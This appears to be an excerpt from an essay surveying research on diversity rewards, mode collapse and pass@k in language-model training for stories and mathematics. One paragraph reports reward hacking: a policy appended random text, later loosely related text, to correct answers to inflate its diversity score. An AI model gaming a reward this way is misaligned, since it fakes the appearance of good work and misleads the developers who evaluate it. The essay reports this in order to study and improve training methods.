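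These tests are useful, but a reward for diversity usually has to work on a group of four to sixteen stories, not 10,000 sentences. Wikipedia's topics are also a poor guide to whether two stories have the same plot.

Another test separates variety of content from variety of wording. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked people to write sets of answers with either high or low variety of content, and to vary the wording in both. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, embedding distance was the best automatic measure of content variety but did worse than human raters, and its performance dropped when wording no longer indicated which sets had more varied content.

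### Alike in meaning, different in form

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people judge 90 pairs of chatbot answers for similarity of meaning and, separately, of form. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the judgements of meaning and 0.14 with those of form. The correlation for form was low enough that it could be due to chance. Matching the answers sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised the correlation for meaning to 0.61.

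They then compared 18 models using 25 measures, from sentence content to punctuation. For each measure they calculated

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{within}}}$$

where the distances are between random answers to any prompts, between two models' answers to one prompt, and between one model's own answers to it. If $N$ is 1, two models differ no more than one model differs from itself. Embedding distance gave 0.91, the highest of the 25. Overlap in wording gave 0.34, and stock openings and closings gave 0.12 and 0.10. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words.

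Part of that contrast comes from the scale. A stock opening hardly depends on the prompt, so the openings of random answers differ about as much as those of two models' answers to one prompt, and $N$ has to be near zero. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is imperfect for such measures and also report the raw distances. These still support them on openings, where the distance between models is nearly five times the distance within one model, compared with 1.7 times for embeddings.

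The choice of measure also determines whether models seem to be converging. Among 15 models released from 2024 to 2026, the embedding distance between models fell by 10%, but the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by nearly 10%. There is firmer evidence that each model has become more repetitive. Variation within a model fell on 17 of the 22 measures where it clearly changed.

A reader of fiction may not care much about this variety of form, which includes headings, bullet points and the way a chatbot signs off. Stories also have features that none of the 25 measures was designed to capture. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examines two of them, the type of opening and the emotional arc (how feelings rise and fall over the story). Variety in both collapsed even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity.

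A family tale, a comedy and a ghost story could each open with the weather and move from grief to acceptance, yet share few phrases and have distant embeddings. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that the policy exploits preferences implicit in the training data, and that training then amplifies those preferences. For example, if raters slightly favour hopeful endings, a diversity reward that ignores endings will not stop every story from ending hopefully.

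### Training on one measure and testing on a similar one

This makes many reported gains from diversity rewards hard to interpret. A policy trained to increase one embedding distance will probably also score well on another, because embedding models tend to capture and miss the same differences. A high score on the second distance is then evidence that training worked, but not that readers would find the stories more varied.

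MoDA, the method with numbered roles, is an example. *Forty Shades of Blue* rewards distance between embeddings, and its main result is that embedding distance more than tripled. The paper also reports a score from a classifier trained to predict whether two answers imply each other, which rose only from 0.400 to 0.472. The two scales aren't comparable, so the smaller rise proves little by itself. But when the method was applied to GLM-4-9B and tested on NoveltyBench's prompts, embedding distance rose from 0.408 to 0.521 while the classifier's score *fell* from 0.544 to 0.502. (The classifier works from embeddings too, so even this check isn't fully independent.)

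A policy can also learn to exploit the distance measure. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model trained on school mathematics learned to give the right answer and then add random text, which made its answers look diverse. When answers unlike the question earned less credit for diversity, the model added text that was superficially related to the question. It stopped doing this when a reward model judged the whole answer, not just the result.

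A better test would use a measure that is chosen before training and differs in kind from the reward. For stories, it could compare emotional arcs and openings. It could also compare themes, feelings and style, which Li and colleagues propose as targets because embedding distances don't specify which properties of a story are worth preserving. The measure would have to be kept out of training, since a policy could learn to exploit it too.

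An LLM judge is a less reliable substitute. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) measured diversity with two embedding models and an LLM judge, and found that the judge often rated low-quality answers as less diverse in content and perspective. The judge's diversity scores may therefore partly reflect quality.

The most direct test is to have readers sort the stories. A researcher could mix stories from the policy before and after training with stories written by people, hide where each came from, and ask readers to put those that tell the same story into one pile. More piles would mean more diversity. Thennal and Hatzel did something similar when they asked people which of two stories was closer to a third. Sorting is slow, but a test needs far fewer judgements than training does. The stories should also come from many prompts, or readers won't notice if the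 policy reuses the same character from one prompt to the next.

Automatic text measures have agreed poorly with readers in a related task, rating short stories. Tutone and colleagues compared seven measures with people's ratings, and most correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity. Two of the seven use distinct word sequences and embedding distance, but they measure diversity within one story, not across a set. The results therefore don't show that the same formulas fail on sets, but they do show that a plausible formula may not match what readers notice.

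### How much diversity is wanted

Even with a perfect measure of diversity, how high the score should be would depend partly on the prompt. Someone who asks a model to roll an imaginary die wants the result to vary, but someone who asks which car to buy may prefer a consistent answer. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues leave open whether a model should behave like one person, who would probably recommend the same car every time, or like a group of people, who would recommend many.

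It also matters how many answers one reader sees. NoveltyBench assumes that after each answer, a user asks for another with probability $p$, and gains nothing from a repeat. The value of $k$ answers is then

$$\frac{1-p}{1-p^k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p^{\,i-1}\,n_i\,u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$, and $n_i$ is 1 if it differs from all earlier answers and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the stories in set A all have a quality of 8 and arrive one plot at a time, while those in set B have a quality of only 5. A reader who stops after one story ($p=0$) gets 8 from set A and 5 from set B. With $p$ at 0.8, the benchmark's setting, set A is worth 4.4 and set B is still worth 5.

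This formula covers a single reader, so it gives no weight to variety across readers. If a million people each ask for one story and all get an excellent one about a lighthouse, neither they nor a developer who tests only individual satisfaction would see the loss of variety.

The diversity of human writing is a natural target, but researchers have to decide which people to include and how to measure diversity. NoveltyBench's human answers came from eight of its authors, who regard the diversity of those answers as a lower bound on human diversity because all eight worked or studied at the same institution. Three leading models of the time roughly matched that diversity when repeatedly asked for a different answer.

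A policy could reach the human score for diversity while leaving out kinds of story that people write. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), researchers gave a model detailed prompts with individual author biographies, which lowered the average similarity of its prize-style fiction from 0.682 to 0.580. The AI texts were on average more diverse within a genre than the human ones, but the two sets didn't fully overlap in the embedding space.

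Human writing may also be the wrong limit for a system meant to explore. If nobody has told a story from inside the lock, rewarding a policy for matching the human range does not encourage it to write one.

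## What success on checkable tasks shows

Some systems trained with automatic rewards have already produced work beyond what humans had done. The clearest cases come from games and mathematics, where a program can check the result. These cases are also the best evidence against the view that a fixed objective hinders discovery, although a system can discover something new and still have narrowed its exploration. Supporters of the four views therefore disagree about how much the cases prove.

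### Surprising play from a fixed reward

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where professionals rarely play, and some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo's network for predicting human moves put the probability of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000. The program played the move anyway because its search, guided by what it had learned from playing against itself, rated it as likely to win.

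AlphaGo was rewarded only for winning, and this reward never changed. That seems to contradict Lehman and Stanley, but AlphaGo's setup differed from their maze in two ways. The reward came only at the end of the game, so an odd-looking move wasn't penalized if the program went on to win. AlphaGo also trained against versions of itself, so its opponents improved as it did. A beginner learns more from playing another beginner, whom it can sometimes beat, than from losing every game to a champion.

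Move 37 was novel compared with human play, but it doesn't show that AlphaGo's play was diverse. If Lee had reached the same position a hundred times, AlphaGo might well have played the same move each time.

*Diversifying AI* (2023) tested whether a varied team of players does better at chess than a single player. It turned AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, into a team that shares one network, with an extra input that selects the player. The players earned one reward for winning and another for playing differently from one another, such as by putting their pieces on different squares. As a group, they solved twice as many hard puzzles as AlphaZero. Choosing the best player for each opening made the team 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, enough to score about 57% against it.

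The varied team outperformed a more uniform team as well as a single player, so the extra tries a team gets at each puzzle don't explain the whole gain. Rewarding only wins had evidently left some good chess unexplored. The bonus for being different was fairly safe here because a player that was merely odd would lose its games.

### An exact score and a varied population

In DeepMind's FunSearch (2023), a language model reads a couple of earlier programs and writes a new one, which an evaluator runs and gives an exact score. One task was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, the largest previously known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

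FunSearch divides its stored programs among separate "islands". Suppose the best program overall finds 490 points, and a program based on a new idea finds only 400. A search that kept only the best program would drop the new one, but on an island where the other programs find 380 points, it survives and can be improved. From time to time, FunSearch clears the worst islands and restarts them with good programs from the others, so a weak idea has limited time to improve.

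AlphaEvolve (2025) edits longer programs and combines islands with a version of the MAP-Elites grid. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. The results were worse when DeepMind switched off evolution and gave the model the same starting program every time, which shows that building on earlier attempts helps. Isolating the value of variety would require a different comparison, with a search that always builds on the single best program.

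Both systems use the score to choose which programs to store, but not to train the language model. The model therefore keeps whatever variety it had at the start, even after a long run of success with one idea. This differs greatly from GRPO, which changes the policy after every group of answers.

### The mathematics of 2026

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

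In summer 2026, the essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* sorted most AI results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Counterexamples are no longer an unusually large share of AI results. According to djbinder, they make up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a similar share, 21%, for the 372 problems on which OpenAI released papers in October.

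The description of AI results as new uses of known techniques is better supported. Leech and colleagues note that one of the most important October papers, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The mathematician Roman Sauer found one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he calls the solutions "deeply creative". Boden would probably agree, since her account of creativity includes unexpected uses of a familiar style.

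*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists, accepts that AI can solve major problems but calls solving them only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then simplify and teach. A rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts might bring much less insight. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that people can interpret AI proofs together, as they already do with very long human ones.

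Even a perfect proof checker can only verify that a proof is correct. People still have to judge whether it is illuminating, which mathematicians also value. The results also provide little evidence about narrowing, because a model needs only one proof to solve a problem, whether or not it could have found others.

### Does training widen or only sharpen?

Researchers study narrowing on checkable tasks with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

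$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Suppose a test has two problems that call for different methods, and training makes the model much better at one and nearly stops it from trying the other method.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt, problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Chance per attempt, problem B | 5% | 0.1% |
| pass@1 | 17.5% | 45% |
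| pass@100 | 99.7% | 55% |

The trained model is much better for a user who asks only once, but a user who can check 100 attempts is better off with the original.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that models trained with verifiable rewards outperformed their base models at small $k$ but did worse than them at large $k$. This held across several model families, training algorithms and kinds of problem. The base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, which suggests that training had sharpened existing abilities. Learning from a stronger model's answers did add new abilities.

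However, a larger $k$ also makes a lucky correct answer more likely. Answers in AIME, a mathematics competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Some of the base models' advantage may come from lucky answers, which would not help anyone who needed a proof.

Pass@k can also fall even as a model learns to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that the model became able to solve some during training but lost the ability to solve others, and the losses increasingly offset the gains. When training used only problems on which the model had failed all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Training on easier problems could lower pass@256. This suggests that much of the narrowing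 comes from continuing to reward what the model can already do.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build new skills out of steps the model can already do. A model that gets each step of a 30-step proof right half the time will complete the proof about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, the model will complete it about 4% of the time. Nobody could have found the proof by sampling from the base model, although this could still be called sharpening because the base model always gave the proof some probability. The distinction between sharpening and widening seems to matter less as problems get longer.

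Researchers still dispute whether training on verifiable rewards gives a model new abilities or only sharpens those it has. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) reports that this training changed a model's final outputs but not how it internally represents errors in arithmetic. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, offers the sensible compromise that training mostly sharpens existing abilities when the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its ability.

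### Why correct answers become alike

A proof checker gives two correct proofs the same reward. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) analyses what happens to the ratio between two correct answers under three training methods, using a framework called Distributional Creative Reasoning.

Under STaR, which trains a model on its own correct answers, the more common of two correct answers becomes steadily more common until it almost entirely replaces the other. Under GRPO, their ratio stays the same on average, but each batch changes it slightly by chance. Nothing corrects these changes, so they accumulate until one answer has nearly disappeared, much as a gene variant can vanish from a small population. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on preferred and rejected answers, evens out the probabilities of preferred answers. It ignores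 how similar they are, so ten rewordings of one proof would each get an equal share.

Sinha and colleagues instead predict a steady drift towards the more common answer. The predictions differ because Sinha and colleagues use the ordinary gradient, which favours common answers, while Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use a version that doesn't. Neither analysis is exact for a real network, where changing the probability of one answer also changes others, but both predict that variety will decline.

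The proposed remedy adds a reward for entropy and subtracts a penalty for similarity,

$$Q = \sum_{y,y'} R(y)\,R(y')\,k(y,y')\,\pi(y)\,\pi(y')$$

where $k$ is the similarity of two answers, and $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a policy is always correct and uses one method 90% of the time and an unrelated one 10% of the time, $Q$ is 0.82. An even split lowers it to 0.5. Wrong answers don't enter the sum, so the policy can't reduce the penalty by finding varied ways to be wrong.

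Too strong a similarity penalty brings back errors, even with a perfect checker. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar show that a wrong answer's probability, relative to a correct one's, is about $e^{-(1-c)/\varepsilon}$, where $c$ is the similarity penalty on the correct answer and $\varepsilon$ is the weight on entropy. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, this ratio is 0.7% with no penalty and 8% when $c$ is 0.5.

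### Extra credit for uncommon solutions

In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler remedy on real models. A checker scores each attempt, and a larger language model groups the attempts by overall strategy, ignoring differences in wording. The method then divides each attempt's GRPO advantage by $f^{\alpha}$, where $f$ is the number of attempts in its group and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.

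In a group of eight attempts at a quadratic equation, with $\alpha$ set to 1, six use the standard formula, and one of those contains a mistake. Another factors the equation correctly, and the last tries to draw a graph and fails. Before the division, each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73.

| Attempt | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|
| Formula, correct (five attempts) | +0.10 each |
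| Factoring, correct | +0.58 |
| Formula, wrong | −0.29 |
| Graph, wrong | −1.73 |

Factoring now gets about six times as much credit as each correct use of the formula. But the same division also penalizes the failed graph six times as heavily as the failed use of the formula. The method protects unusual strategies that already work and discourages those that don't work yet. A clumsy first story told from inside the lock faces the same problem.

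Even so, the method preserved more variety than ordinary training did. The table shows pass@k averaged over all values of $k$ from 1 to 256 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions, and this test used only the mathematical ones.

| Training | AIME | Humanity's Last Exam | Physics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 0.291 | 0.322 | 0.682 |
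| Ordinary GRPO | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.304 | 0.686 |
| Extra credit for rare strategies | 0.335 | 0.291 | 0.347 | 0.690 |

Ordinary training left the model worse than it started on three of the four tests, consistent with what Yue and colleagues had found. The extra credit reversed the loss on all three, but on Humanity's Last Exam it only returned the model to its starting level. With a newer Qwen model, the method's lead over other ways of encouraging exploration was small (0.264 against 0.261 on the exam, for $k$ up to 128).

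### From a word game to creative writing

Training on a checkable task might improve stories without anyone scoring them, if the task exercises the same abilities as creative work. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues tested this in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) using Codenames, a game in which one player gives a single-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words on a board and away from the rest. For example, "platform" could link *chair*, *altar* and *stage*.

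The reward is the share of target words that the partner finds, minus the share of other words it picks by mistake and the share of its guesses that aren't on the board. If there are four of each kind of word and the partner picks three targets and one other word, the reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The partner guessing from the clues was a fixed language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program can count the correct guesses, but whether a clue works depends on what Gemini associates with it, so a clue that only people would understand scores badly.

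Deshpande and colleagues trained three Qwen models on the game, with no KL penalty, and tested them on ten creativity benchmarks. The largest model improved on eight of the ten, and on 20 of the 23 separate measures. The table gives some results before and after training. For the test in the first row, the model lists ten words as different in meaning as possible, and does this 100 times.

| Measure | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
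|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words in all 100 lists | 201 → 101 | 158 → 106 | 259 → 283 |
| Creativity of five-sentence stories | 2.28 → 2.15 | 2.67 → 2.67 | 2.67 → 2.86 |
| Creativity of 1,000-word stories (of 100) | 31.42 → 31.71 | 39.25 → 39.61 | 48.20 → 48.84 |
| AIME 2024 problems solved | 43% → 57% | 67% → 70% | 80% → 67% |

The two smaller models improved at mathematics and used far fewer distinct words, while the largest got worse at mathematics and used more distinct words. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that small models get their reward by becoming more precise on easy boards, whereas a model that can already solve those has to look for less obvious links. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and the largest model's drop on AIME was only four problems out of 30.

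The gains in storytelling are small, and an LLM judge scored them. The study also didn't compare this training with the same training on a game that doesn't involve word associations, so part of the effect may come from reward training in general. *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025), which rewarded associative thinking directly, reports larger gains of 8% to 13%, with the biggest in storytelling.

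Neither result shows that the stories became more varied as a set, because Deshpande and colleagues measured variety only within each story. The word lists come closest to a test of narrowing, and two of the three models failed it badly.

### What carries over to stories and art

Of the methods that work on checkable tasks, keeping a varied population is the easiest to apply to story writing. A system can maintain separate groups of drafts and search without changing the language model. It can also score only the finished story, so a strange opening can survive if the ending makes sense of it, much as an odd move in Go can survive if it leads to a win. Giving extra reward for rare strategies requires a way to group stories by plot or approach, which is difficult but doesn't require agreement about which story is best.

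Creative work has no exact check, and the other features work less well without one. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is excellent, and a judge recognises every excellent draft but also passes 1% of the rest. Among 10,000 drafts, it passes the ten excellent ones and about 100 others, so only about 9% of the drafts it passes are excellent. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs. Searching through huge numbers of unlikely attempts therefore works in mathematics, but in fiction somebody still has to read the selected drafts to find the excellent ones.

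Even a judge that made no mistakes about today's taste would differ from a proof checker, because a proof stays correct when taste changes. AlphaGo's commentators could change their minds about move 37 once they saw how the game went. A story told from inside a lock has no final result that could change readers' minds in the same way, and they might take years to decide that they like it.

Developers can still check parts of a creative work. A program can count the lines of a sonnet, and a developer could score a detective story by whether a reader model identifies the murderer only after the last clue. Like the reward in Codenames, that score would measure one way the work affects a reader. But a dull mystery with a well-placed clue would also get full marks, so the score could support a judgement of quality but not replace it.
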